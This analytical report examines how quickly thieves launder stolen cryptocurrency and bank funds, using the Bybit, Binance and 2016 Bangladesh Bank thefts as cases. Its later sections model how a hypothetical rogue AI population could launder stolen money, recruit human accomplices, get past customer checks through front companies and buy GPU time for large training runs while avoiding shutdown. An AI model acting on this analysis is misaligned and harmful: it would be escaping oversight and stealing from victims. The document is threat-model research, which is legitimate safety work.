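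Thieves stole Bybit's ether on 21 February 2025 and turned most of it into bitcoin within about two weeks. They made heavy use of THORChain, a decentralized exchange that swaps coins between blockchains and does not check who its users are. In *LOCARD*, Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) collected THORChain's official records of 151,461 swaps in 2025, which show a surge of ether-to-bitcoin swaps from 1 to 3 March, eight to ten days after the theft.

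Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) found that $1.38 billion of the Bybit money, or 95%, crossed bridges to other blockchains, and that $72 million was frozen and $38 million recovered. Crossing to another blockchain makes money harder to trace, and bitcoin can go into a coinjoin, a joint transaction that combines many people's coins to obscure who owned which. The thieves did not need bitcoin to escape a blacklist. At the end of the two weeks, they still held cryptocurrency that investigators were looking for and that was hard to spend.

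### The first four weeks after Binance

The Binance thieves started much faster than the Ronin thieves, because Tether and Circle were about to freeze their stablecoins.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the theft | What investigators saw |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 0 | The thieves swap stablecoins for ether, much of it within about half an hour |
| 2 November | 4 | The coins have passed through about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, in some 40,000 transactions |
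| 17 November | 19 | After two quiet weeks, $137 million in ether moves, and swaps into bitcoin begin |
| 19–20 November | 21–22 | Another $594 million in ether moves, part of it through swap services |
| 27 November | 29 | More than $600 million has passed through THORChain, and $342 million through coinjoins |

The wallet count comes from Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, as reported by Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Basis Desk's *Binance Hack Wallets Move $137M in ETH to Thorchain* (2026) covers 17 November. The last row comes from AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

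The sums in the table overlap, so adding them would count some money more than once. Ether that moved on 17 November could have moved again two days later. Elliptic warns that the THORChain figure may include money that went through more than once. Coinjoins take only bitcoin, so some of the $342 million that went through them was probably stolen ether that had already passed through THORChain. The rest may be bitcoin that the thieves took directly from Binance.

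The coinjoin figure is the most informative of these because a coinjoin makes coins much harder to follow. The ether and bitcoin the thieves originally held would have been worth $1.74 billion on 20 November. If the $342 million counts each coin once, about a fifth of that holding had gone through a coinjoin after four weeks. AsiaOne describes the launderers as "moving closer to cashing out" and reports Elliptic's view that they still need a service such as an over-the-counter broker to turn the coins into cash.

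### Timing across many thefts

Global Ledger, which sells software for spotting suspicious transactions, timed 255 thefts from 2025 that were worth $4.04 billion in total. Its averages give this sequence:

| Event | Average time after the theft |
|---|---|
| Thief first moves the coins | 17 hours |
| First public report of the theft | 1.5 days |
| First deposit at a mixer, exchange or similar company | 5.2 days |
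| Last such deposit | 9.3 days |

In the second half of the year, thieves took nearly 19 hours on average to move the coins, but a few slow cases inflated that figure. Most thieves (58%) moved them within 15 minutes, and the fastest took two seconds. In about three quarters of the thefts, the coins moved before anyone reported them stolen.

The average of 9.3 days covers only part of the laundering. Global Ledger stops the count when the last coins reach a mixer or an exchange, because it considers tracing unreliable after that. A thief who used a mixer still has only cryptocurrency at that point. The average also seems to leave out the slowest thieves. About half the thefts had their last deposit within 29 days, and another 6% took longer than a month. In the remaining 44%, the thieves had presumably not finished when Global Ledger stopped collecting data.

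Large sums take even longer to launder. According to Global Ledger, mixers and other privacy services received $650 million of the year's stolen money and exchanges received $530 million, together at most 29% of the total. Another $1.97 billion had never moved or had stopped moving. These figures count some money more than once. The amounts for bridges, decentralized finance, mixers and exchanges add up to $4.09 billion, and including the idle money brings the total to about $6.1 billion, roughly 50% more than the thieves stole.

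Fu and colleagues studied fewer thefts in more detail. They started from public investigations of 27 attacks between 2020 and 2025 in which the thieves used Tornado Cash or Railgun, a similar service, and checked each reported transaction on the blockchain. Then they traced the money backward from every deposit and forward from every withdrawal. For comparison, they did the same for other people who used the mixers on the same days.

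Stolen funds took a median of 10.5 days to get from their source to the mixer, compared with 2.8 hours for other users' funds. After leaving the mixer, they took a median of 6.7 days to reach an exchange, bridge or other identifiable service, compared with two hours for other users' funds. Adding medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a typical stolen coin takes more than two weeks, not counting its time inside the mixer, to reach such a service, which may only be another bridge.

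The 10.5 days and Global Ledger's average of 5.2 days measure different things. Global Ledger times the first deposit in each theft, whereas Fu and colleagues appear to count every deposit, and a third of those deposits come from Ronin alone. Their sample also includes only cases that investigators worked out. It leaves out thieves who laundered their money unnoticed, who may have been faster or slower.

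### What investigators can still follow

Stolen coins are easier to sell once investigators have lost track of them, so how fast a thief can convert them depends partly on how good the tracing is. A swap through THORChain does not hide much, because the user has to specify where the new coins should go, and those instructions appear on a public blockchain.

Most bridges are harder to trace. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Opacity*, surveyed 131 of them and found that only 17% let outsiders look up where a transfer went. They built a program to trace transfers without such a lookup. A language model reads a bridge's public documentation and some sample transfers, then identifies which details must appear on both blockchains. The program then searches for pairs of transactions that share those details. In tests on seven bridges, it found 92.5% of these pairs.

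For the Bybit theft, the program matched 754 swaps from ether to bitcoin worth $105.6 million, and THORChain's logs confirmed every match. It also found 743 cases in which THORChain had returned the ether, which could have been miscounted as laundered money. The matched swaps cover only about 7% of what Bybit lost, so they demonstrate the method but don't reconstruct the whole laundering operation. Lin and colleagues say the program cannot follow coins through a company's private records, or through services that use cryptography to remove the link between deposits and withdrawals.

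Yu and Knottenbelt gave AI agents a harder version of the task. The agents started from a payout and had to find the matching deposit from its timing and amount. When the thief had swapped ether for bitcoin, the agents' first guess was right only 4% of the time, but the correct deposit was among their top 50 candidates 93% of the time. An ordinary script following the same rules did just as well. Each trace took one to two minutes and cost about $0.20. Elliptic counted 40,000 transactions in the first days after the Binance theft. Running one trace for each would cost $8,000 at that price.

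Mixers are a bigger obstacle. Fu and colleagues tried three standard ways of linking deposits to withdrawals, such as looking for an address that appears in both, and the best found anything in only 4 of the 27 cases. Their own program instead analyzes behavior, including how the money arrived and how it moved afterward. In tests on thefts not used to develop it, 96% of the transactions it flagged were correct. *FLOWSHIELD* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with an analysis of the transaction network. In tests on three datasets, one from the Bybit laundering, this system averaged 98% on a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed transactions.

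These programs might not slow a thief down. Flagging a transaction stops the money only if the next company to receive it checks and refuses. On 31 October the FBI published a list of the Binance attacker's addresses and asked the operators of THORChain, among others, to block them. THORChain says it does not censor transactions, and four weeks later it had handled more than $600 million of the stolen money.

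### What sets the pace

A swap service can pay out only the coins that its backers have put in, and a large order gets a bad price. Bridges together carry about $15 billion a month, or $500 million a day, according to figures that Lin and colleagues cite. The Binance thieves' 420,000 ether, worth about $980 million after the theft, equals roughly two days of that traffic. If the thieves kept to a tenth of the traffic, or $50 million a day, converting the ether would take about 20 days. The observed pace is similar, at about $60 million a day if nearly all of the $600 million went through THORChain after 17 November. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned at most $1 million in fees, or less than 0.2%.

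Mixing a record haul takes longer, because a mixer hides coins among other people's coins. If half the money in it comes from one theft, someone who guesses that a withdrawal is stolen will be right half the time. Tornado Cash received $2.05 billion on Ethereum in 2025, by Global Ledger's count. If other users kept depositing at that rate, a thief who wanted to stay below 20% of the total could deposit $43 million a month and would need 23 months to mix $980 million. At a 50% share, the thief could finish in under six months, but with much less protection.

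Brokers' capacity is the hardest limit to measure because they deal in private. Data from exchanges give an idea of how limited the routes for cashing out can be. Exchanges received $530 million from the thefts of 2025, with $453 million arriving in the first half of the year and $77 million in the second. Global Ledger thinks thieves were avoiding exchanges that had become more likely to block them. Even at the full-year rate, the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody froze at Binance would take more than six years to pass through exchanges. Brokers outside the exchanges add to this capacity, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

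A thief can also leave the laundering to others by selling the coins early. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. If it took a lump sum for the Binance coins, North Korea may have had its money within days, and the November transfers show only how fast the buyers were working. If it took a percentage, it may have to wait until the launderers cash out. The blockchain does not show which arrangement it made, so public evidence of how quickly the thieves got their money is weak, even for a theft watched this closely.

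Attention from investigators also slows thieves, though how much is unclear. From the first half of 2025 to the second, thieves' average head start over public reports shrank from 23 hours to 11, while the average time to the last deposit rose from 8 days to 10.6. Global Ledger concludes that faster reporting made thieves more cautious. Two half-years are thin evidence, especially as one of them included Bybit, but thieves could plausibly be waiting for interest to fade, even though their holdings could lose value in the meantime.

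### Scripts or AI agents

During the first days after the Binance theft, the coins moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic. At that rate, going through 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days, so the transfers must have continued almost without a break. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, described the laundering as "on autopilot", but thought it was more likely automation with human oversight than the work of an AI agent. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis similarly told Greig that prepared procedures start the next phase whenever a wallet receives funds or a swap service has enough coins available.

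Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic found no evidence of decisions by AI agents. This doesn't rule out AI involvement, because a blockchain records transfers but not the reasoning behind them, and a program with fixed rules leaves the same trail whether a person or an AI wrote it. The regular timing does suggest that neither a person nor an AI was deciding on each transfer as it happened.

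If ordinary scripts can do this work, a rogue AI population very likely could too. It would gain little from thinking faster than human launderers, though. Stolen funds already move within seconds or minutes, and the later delays depend mostly on how much money other people have put into swap services and mixers, and on how much brokers will buy.

### How much has to arrive in time

Ari Redbord, the head of policy at TRM Labs, told Reuters that laundering the Binance money could take months or even years, but that cashing out even a fraction would be a windfall for North Korea. The second point matters more for a rogue AI population that becomes dangerous at a fixed level of wealth, because it might reach that level by laundering only part of what it stole.

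In the most pessimistic case for Binance, the thieves keep about $1.17 billion. A population in their position would need to launder only 5% of the coins to have $60 million. At an even pace, it would have that much within six months even if laundering all the coins took almost ten years. If no money came in for the first two months, it would still have $60 million within six months as long as laundering all the coins took no more than about six and a half years.

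A smaller theft leaves much less room for slow laundering. If a population stole $285 million, the amount taken from Drift, and lost the same 20% to fees and nothing else, it would need to launder just over a quarter of the coins within six months. That requires a steady pace that would launder all the coins in 23 months, or in 15 if the first two months brought in nothing.

Assuming an even pace probably overstates how much the thief could cash out early on, because exchanges and police are watching most closely when the first coins reach a broker. Still, the amounts are modest. To have $60 million after six months, a population that pays 20% in fees has to cash out $12.5 million a month, less than a third of the average rate at which the Ronin thieves put money into Tornado Cash. If the population couldn't manage that, it would probably be because it couldn't find brokers willing to buy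 so soon after the theft.

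## The 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and why banks are harder to rob this way

A rogue AI population might also try to rob a bank. In February 2016 hackers tried to take about $951 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, but nearly 90% of the money never left the bank's account. US prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over the attack, so North Korea was probably behind both this theft and the record cryptocurrency thefts. The results therefore probably differed largely because of the kind of money the thieves targeted.

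### From forged orders to casino chips

Bangladesh Bank keeps its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). It controls the account through SWIFT, a network banks use to send each other payment orders. Much of the public detail about the theft comes from Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), one of the largest banks in the Philippines. In *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, the New York judge Andrea Masley (2022) summarized the allegations and assumed they were true for an early ruling. RCBC denies taking part in any conspiracy.

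The hackers began sending malicious emails to Bangladesh Bank's staff in January 2015, and a year later they could log in to SWIFT as the bank. In May 2015, accomplices in Manila used fake driver's licenses to arrange for RCBC to open five US dollar accounts under false names. Each account held $500 and lay untouched for almost nine months.

On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, after Bangladesh Bank had closed for the weekend, the hackers sent the New York Fed 36 payment orders for nearly $1 billion. It paid one, which sent $20 million to Sri Lanka. It rejected the other 35 because they did not name the correspondent banks, the US banks that would pass the money on to banks abroad. The hackers added the missing names to 34 of these and sent them again. The New York Fed paid four, worth $81 million, and held back 30. Most accounts give 35 orders and $951 million, probably because they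 leave out the one order that the hackers never sent again.

The order for Sri Lanka misspelled the word "Foundation" in the recipient's name. Banks handling the payment became suspicious, and Bangladesh Bank got the $20 million back.

The $81 million reached four of the false accounts in Manila on Friday 5 February, and accomplices moved $22.7 million of it that day. RCBC put a hold on the accounts that evening, but a senior manager had it lifted after 45 minutes. Bangladesh Bank sent messages to stop the payments on Monday, a public holiday in the Philippines. RCBC did not receive them until 9:11 on Tuesday morning, because somebody had logged the bank out of SWIFT on Sunday.

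Most of the money was still in the accounts at that point. According to the allegations that Masley quotes in a second ruling in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), RCBC forwarded the messages to the branch, which moved out $58.2 million, or 72% of what had arrived, by 11:37. RCBC did not restore the hold until 3:31 p.m., when about $68,000 remained.

A money transfer company, Philrem, changed much of the stolen money into Philippine pesos. It sent about $29 million to the Solaire casino for gambling chips and about $21 million to the company that ran the Midas casino, and it delivered $30.6 million in cash. These sums account for nearly all of the $81 million. Players could exchange their chips each night for "clean, untraceable cash", in the complaint's words.

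### Ten years of court cases

The Philippine government recovered $15 million from a casino owner and returned it, but $66.4 million was still missing in November 2026, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com. The Daily Ittefaq's *Court defers probe report submission to July 2* (2025) puts the amount recovered at about $18 million.

A Philippine court convicted Maia Santos Deguito, the former manager of the RCBC branch, on eight counts of money laundering. *Ex-bank manager guilty of money laundering* (2019) reports that the court sentenced her to four to seven years on each count, fined her $109 million, and let her stay free on bail while she appealed. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in February 2023, according to ABS-CBN News. The Philippine central bank had already fined RCBC 1 billion pesos, then about $21 million.

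The American case has moved slowly. In February 2024 a New York appeals court dismissed three of Bangladesh Bank's claims against RCBC but let the rest proceed (Inquirer, *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist*, 2024). It also found that New York had no jurisdiction over four of the individual defendants (New York Appellate Digest, 2024). Lawyers were still collecting evidence two years later, when a former governor of Bangladesh Bank flew to the United States to give a deposition (The Financial Express, *Ex-BB chief Mansur to testify in NY court on April 10*, 2026).

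In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). RCBC's assets are mostly outside Bangladesh, so the order may be hard to enforce, and bdnews24.com still counted the $66.4 million as missing 14 months later. The criminal investigation in Bangladesh is also unfinished, and on 25 November 2026 the court postponed the deadline for the police report for the hundredth time, to 30 December.

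### What stopped most of the money

The $951 million ended up in four places.

| What happened to the money | Amount | Share of the attempted sum |
|---|---|---|
| It never left the New York Fed | $850 million | 89% |
| It left, but came back from Sri Lanka | $20 million | 2% |
| It reached Manila, and the authorities recovered it | $15 million | 2% |
| It reached Manila and is still missing | $66 million | 7% |

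About 11% of the attempted sum left the account, and 7% was not recovered. At Binance, 55% of the stolen sum stayed within the thieves' reach after the freezes. These percentages are not quite comparable, because nobody has published how much the Binance thieves tried to take. But the bank clearly did better at keeping money from leaving the account.

After the money had left, the bank did worse. Only about 18% of the $81 million that reached Manila ever came back. Counting the Sri Lankan payment as well, Bangladesh Bank recovered about 35% of what the New York Fed paid out, compared with the 45% that companies froze at Binance. (Frozen money is not yet recovered money, so even this comparison flatters Binance a little.)

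The main protection was that a second institution had to carry out the orders. The hackers could do anything on SWIFT that Bangladesh Bank's own staff could do, but they did not control the New York Fed. The Fed first rejected orders with missing details, and the hackers got past that check within hours. The later review of the 30 remaining orders saved far more money. A blockchain has no equivalent step, so thieves who control an exchange's signing system don't have to convince anyone else.

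This protection depended partly on luck. The New York Fed paid five forged orders, and the thieves might have stolen more if they had filled in the forms correctly and spelled "Foundation" right. Language models rarely make such spelling mistakes. An AI thief could also study a bank's past orders and imitate their usual amounts and recipients, but this would limit how much it could take at once.

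### Bank money and cryptocurrency compared

| | Bank payment | Cryptocurrency transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Finality | The receiving bank can return the money if it still has it and cooperates | Usually nobody can reverse it |
| Hours | Many offices close at night, on weekends and on holidays | Blockchains run all the time |
| Identity checks | Every account needs a named holder | An address needs only a pair of keys |
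| Accomplices | The thief needs them before the theft, to provide accounts | The thief needs them mainly afterwards, to cash out |
| Trail | Private bank records, often under secrecy laws | A public ledger, up to the point where a mixer or coinjoin hides the coins |
| Power to freeze | Any bank that holds the money | Stablecoin issuers and companies with custody, but usually nobody for bitcoin or ether in a private wallet |

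Not every row favors the bank. Closing hours, which are meant to slow payments, mostly delayed the victim's response here. The thieves struck as the weekend began in Dhaka, and the holiday in Manila gave them an extra day. RCBC received the messages to stop the payments more than four days after the forged orders. Tether needed only 37 minutes at Binance, in part because it could act at any hour and did not need a branch manager's help.

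The trail was also harder to follow than it would have been on a blockchain. Bank records are private, and ten years after the theft RCBC was still asking the New York court to seal documents. Masley (2026), in a further ruling in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, agreed to seal several of them because publishing them would break Philippine bank secrecy law. Police and courts can demand such records, but requests to another country take time, and the records stop once someone takes the money out in cash.

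RCBC's identity checks failed completely at first. Staff did not verify the false customers' jobs, and nobody followed up when four of the five welcome letters came back as undeliverable. A thief can get around a worldwide rule that accounts need named holders by finding one careless bank that can receive a large transfer. However, opening the accounts took months of preparation and, unlike creating a blockchain address, exposed real people to arrest. Prosecutors were able to convict Deguito.

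The need for accomplices is probably the biggest obstacle for an AI. The hacking took place entirely on computers, and AI agents might be able to do much of it. But people had to arrange the accounts with a branch manager, change tens of millions of dollars into pesos, deliver cash and sit at gambling tables for weeks. Masley wrote in 2023 that without RCBC's New York accounts and its alleged help in the Philippines, the money "would have no place to go". A population of AI agents could recruit people online, but it would have to trust them with all the money and could hardly go to the police if they kept it.

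Thieves with good accomplices, though, can turn money stolen from a bank into cash very quickly. Philrem made its cash deliveries between 5 and 13 February, within nine days of the theft. Four weeks after the Binance theft, the launderers still seemed to need a broker to turn the coins into cash. The money in Manila became spendable sooner, but mostly as pesos and casino chips, which are little use for renting computers on another continent until somebody deposits them in a bank or uses them to buy cryptocurrency.

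The sum was also much smaller. If the thieves got all $66 million and paid their helpers 20% of it, they had $53 million left, about $7 million short of the $60 million chip order. The real amount may be lower, because gamblers lose money and Solaire confiscated about $2.3 million in casino chips and cash when it ended the games in March.

### Whether cryptocurrency is catching up

Stablecoins have narrowed the gap because their issuers can freeze coins, much as a bank can freeze an account. In the Binance case, they did so faster than RCBC did in 2016. But issuers normally act after a transfer, once somebody has told them that the coins are stolen. They do not review each large payment before it goes through, and that kind of review saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money.

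Exchanges could add such a step by delaying very large withdrawals until an outside company has approved them. That company's checks would have to be independent, unlike those of Bybit's approvers, who all relied on the same altered software. The delay would annoy customers, who use cryptocurrency partly because it moves quickly.

As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers had stopped the same 89% of the Binance theft that the New York Fed stopped in 2016. The thieves would have taken about $670 million instead of $6.3 billion. If companies had then frozen 45% of that, about $370 million would have remained, still six times the price of the chip order. Better checks would prevent most of the loss, but the largest exchanges hold so much that the checks would not keep a thief's haul below a threshold in the tens of millions.

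### Bank thefts since 2016

SWIFT responded to the theft with a Customer Security Programme, which sets security rules for the computers banks connect to the network and requires banks to report each year whether they comply. The programme addresses the weakness at Bangladesh Bank, where hackers got from an employee's email to the payment system. The Philippines closed another gap in 2017 by extending its money-laundering law to casinos, which had been exempt from reporting suspicious transactions.

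No hack through SWIFT appears to have taken as much since. Thieves tried to move about $60 million out of Taiwan's Far Eastern International Bank in 2017, but the bank recovered nearly all of it. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million in 2018. These smaller losses are consistent with better security, but they don't prove that the new rules were the reason. By then, North Korean hackers also had an easier target in cryptocurrency exchanges, which were growing quickly.

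A comparable theft did succeed outside SWIFT in mid-2025, when thieves took roughly $140 million from accounts that Brazilian financial institutions held at the country's central bank. They got in through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller institutions to Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Police arrested an employee who they said had sold his login details. Pix settles payments within seconds at any hour, so the thieves did not have to wait for a weekend, and there was little time to review an order. The thieves soon turned part of the money into cryptocurrency, and the authorities froze part of the rest.

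This case suggests that banks are harder to rob this way mainly because payments are slow and outsiders review them. As more countries adopt instant payments, some bank accounts will become nearly as exposed as a hot wallet. A thief will still need accounts in somebody's name to receive the money, but may need them for only a few minutes before exchanging it for cryptocurrency.

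## Turning sudden money into AI capability

A rogue AI population with laundered money still has to find something useful to buy and somebody willing to sell it. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the rate at which a recipient can turn new money into useful capability. Money beyond that is wasted or sits idle. If the population's absorptive capacity is low, a $1 billion theft may help it little more in the first year than a $200 million theft would.

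### Why firms and countries struggle with sudden money

Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm can hire people and borrow money much faster than it can produce managers who know the business and each other. Only experienced managers can plan an expansion, and they also have to train the newcomers, so a firm that grows too fast becomes less efficient. If a firm starts with 100 experienced managers and each manager, including the new ones, can train one more a year, it needs almost seven years to reach 10,000, however rich it is.

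Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the term famous in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), although they applied it to knowledge. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. That ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company without chemists gets little from buying chemistry patents, however many it buys.

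Countries that receive a lot of aid or strike oil face similar limits. *Too Much and Too Fast?* (Presbitero, 2016) found that World Bank projects in developing countries were less likely to succeed if they began while the government was rapidly increasing public investment, though the effect was fairly small. *Absorbing a Windfall of Foreign Exchange* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2013) models a country that has to produce some of what it needs at home, such as roads and trained teachers. This takes time, so a sensible government keeps part of the windfall abroad until the country can use it.

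### What changes when workers can be copied

Most of Penrose's limit doesn't apply to AI agents, because a copy starts with everything the original knew. At the speed of the Palisade experiments, 100 agents could become 10,000 in seven hours or less if enough machines were ready.

Cohen and Levinthal's limit applies more strongly to agents. They argued that an organization learns more when its members know different things, and copies of one model know the same things. If one agent doesn't know how to keep a huge training run from failing, 10,000 copies won't either. The copies could learn by experimenting, but experiments take time and computing power.

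A windfall tends to raise the price of whatever a country can't import. The research on this effect is relevant to a rogue population wherever it needs something that takes time to build or that few people will sell to it. The population would be too small a customer to affect world chip prices, but it could soon push up the prices charged by the few sellers willing to deal with an anonymous buyer.

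Windfalls can also start fights over the money. *The Voracity Effect* (Tornell and Lane, 1999) presents a model in which powerful groups respond to a windfall by grabbing so much that the economy grows more slowly. AI copies with the same aims would have less reason to fight, but any people they hired might steal some of the money.

### What is for sale

The table lists what a population might buy. The times are rough estimates for a buyer with money but no reputation.

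| Purchase | Time to get started | What limits the amount |
|---|---|---|
| A few rented chips | Minutes | Payment and identity checks, and the number of sellers |
| Thousands of linked chips | Weeks or months | Supply, long contracts and questions about who owns the customer |
| Its own hardware | Months for servers, often over a year for a data center | Delivery, electricity, a building and people to run it |
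| Access to a commercial model | Minutes | The developer can monitor use and close accounts |
| Human labor | Days or weeks | Trust, supervision and workers' suspicion |
| Data and online services | Seconds to days | How much of what is on offer is useful |

Small amounts of computing are easy to rent. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly rental of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, with no contract and about 90 seconds of setup. Software can place the orders. A physical server for one customer takes one to three days.

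Some sellers of data and services already take payment from software. Marino and Juels describe x402, a standard that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins for each request. They also note that a smart contract can guarantee payment once a seller has delivered. This protects the seller from nonpayment, but not from the legal risk of accepting stolen coins.

Buying hardware would free the population from having to rent it, but it would be expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion a gigawatt, or $50 million a megawatt. The population would also need people to sign for deliveries, install the machines and let in electricians. Those people would know where the hardware was, and the police might soon find out from them.

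### Prices, contracts and questions

Rental prices in late 2026 depended heavily on the chip and the seller. The table compares market prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) with the cloud company Nebius's list prices, reported in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Nvidia chip | Market price per hour, 28 November | Nebius price per hour, from 1 October |
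|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 |

The order for 10,000 H100s over three months, which cost $60 million at the October price, would cost about $65 million at $2.95 an hour and $99 million at Nebius's price. A population that had to pay list prices would therefore need about 50% more.

Short contracts are expensive too. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gets about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months. On five-year contracts, suppliers get $9.7–18.7 million. A customer who can't commit to five years pays two to four times as much for a year of computing. A fugitive population might still prefer the short contract, since it couldn't count on surviving that long. One megawatt would cost it $10 million for three months, while the cheapest five-year contract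 would commit it to more than $48 million.

Sellers, however, like long commitments. Aran Khanna of Archera, a cloud cost company, says AI is forcing buyers into multi-year commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's large blocks of committed cloud capacity were mostly sold out through 2027 (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved*). Amazon reserves some capacity for customers without commitments, but users reported trouble getting even ordinary machines that way.

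Other evidence from the same weeks suggests a glut. The Information described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the hourly rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. He expects US limits on Chinese customers to free up more chips.

Both can be true if the shortage is mainly in large clusters. Elon Musk said in December that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links between chips, but falling for clusters under 5,000 chips that don't need such links. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) adds that capacity for 1,024 or more chips was short even at a premium. Musk has an interest in talking up large clusters because SpaceX rents them out, but Amazon's sold-out blocks fit the same pattern.

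A server glut could also help a rogue population, because a company with unsold servers has less reason to turn away a strange customer. Identity checks would then limit the population's access to computing power more than supply would.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes some of those checks stricter. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centers to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licensing requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip power equal here to roughly 760 H100s.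 The requirement applies to customers whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule isn't aimed at rogue AI, and a front company elsewhere might fall outside the licensing requirement. But to establish that, the seller has to find out where a large customer is based and who owns it. A population ordering 10,000 H100s would exceed the limit about 13 times over and would need convincing answers, probably including a real person as owner. Buying from many unconnected sellers would attract fewer questions, but the population would lose the fast links.

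Middlemen can weaken these checks. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese firms remote access to US chips. If the suspicions are correct, a middleman can supply restricted buyers with a lot of computing. A rogue population would also need a middleman willing to accept stolen coins, and Megaspeed's trouble gives others a reason to be cautious.

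### The cost of a large training run

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful example because regulators have used that number as a threshold for especially powerful models. An H100 in a well-run cluster might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed. The cost follows in two steps:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

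69 million × $2.95 ≈ $205 million

To finish in 100 days, the population would need about 29,000 chips. It could instead use about 13,000 B200s, which are each a little over twice as fast, but renting them at $9.52 per chip per hour would cost about $290 million. Buying them would cost far more. Huang's figure implies $1.25 billion if they needed 25 megawatts in all.

One record theft could pay the rent for the H100 run. Even if the thieves who took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 end up with only $1.2 billion of it, they could pay that rent almost six times. Finding 29,000 linked chips would be much harder than paying for them, since even a block of 1,024 is hard to get. The population could use fewer chips for longer at about the same total rent, but it would run a greater risk of being shut down before it finished. The last column below uses the 5% monthly chance of destruction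 from earlier examples.

| H100s | Time to complete the run | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 100 days | 84% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 61% |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 38% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | under 1% |

These times are for chips in one fast cluster. Chips constantly exchange model updates during ordinary training, so the same chips spread across many sellers would usually take longer.

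A run of this size is now within the range that a leading developer uses. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish says that some models used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A 10²⁵-operation run would cost about $20 million and need 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

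backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that computing nobody monitors may already be enough to be dangerous. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

$205 million of computing would not give a rogue population a 2026 Claude, though the worry is reasonable. Anthropic doesn't publish the methods that make its training efficient, and McCandlish thinks they are better than its competitors'. With less efficient methods, the same number of operations produces a weaker model. The population would also need good training data and the know-how to keep thousands of chips working together. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in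 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on work other than the final training runs of the models it released.

The population could get more for its money by improving a model it already has. Most of a model's training goes into pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, doesn't reflect this later stage. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

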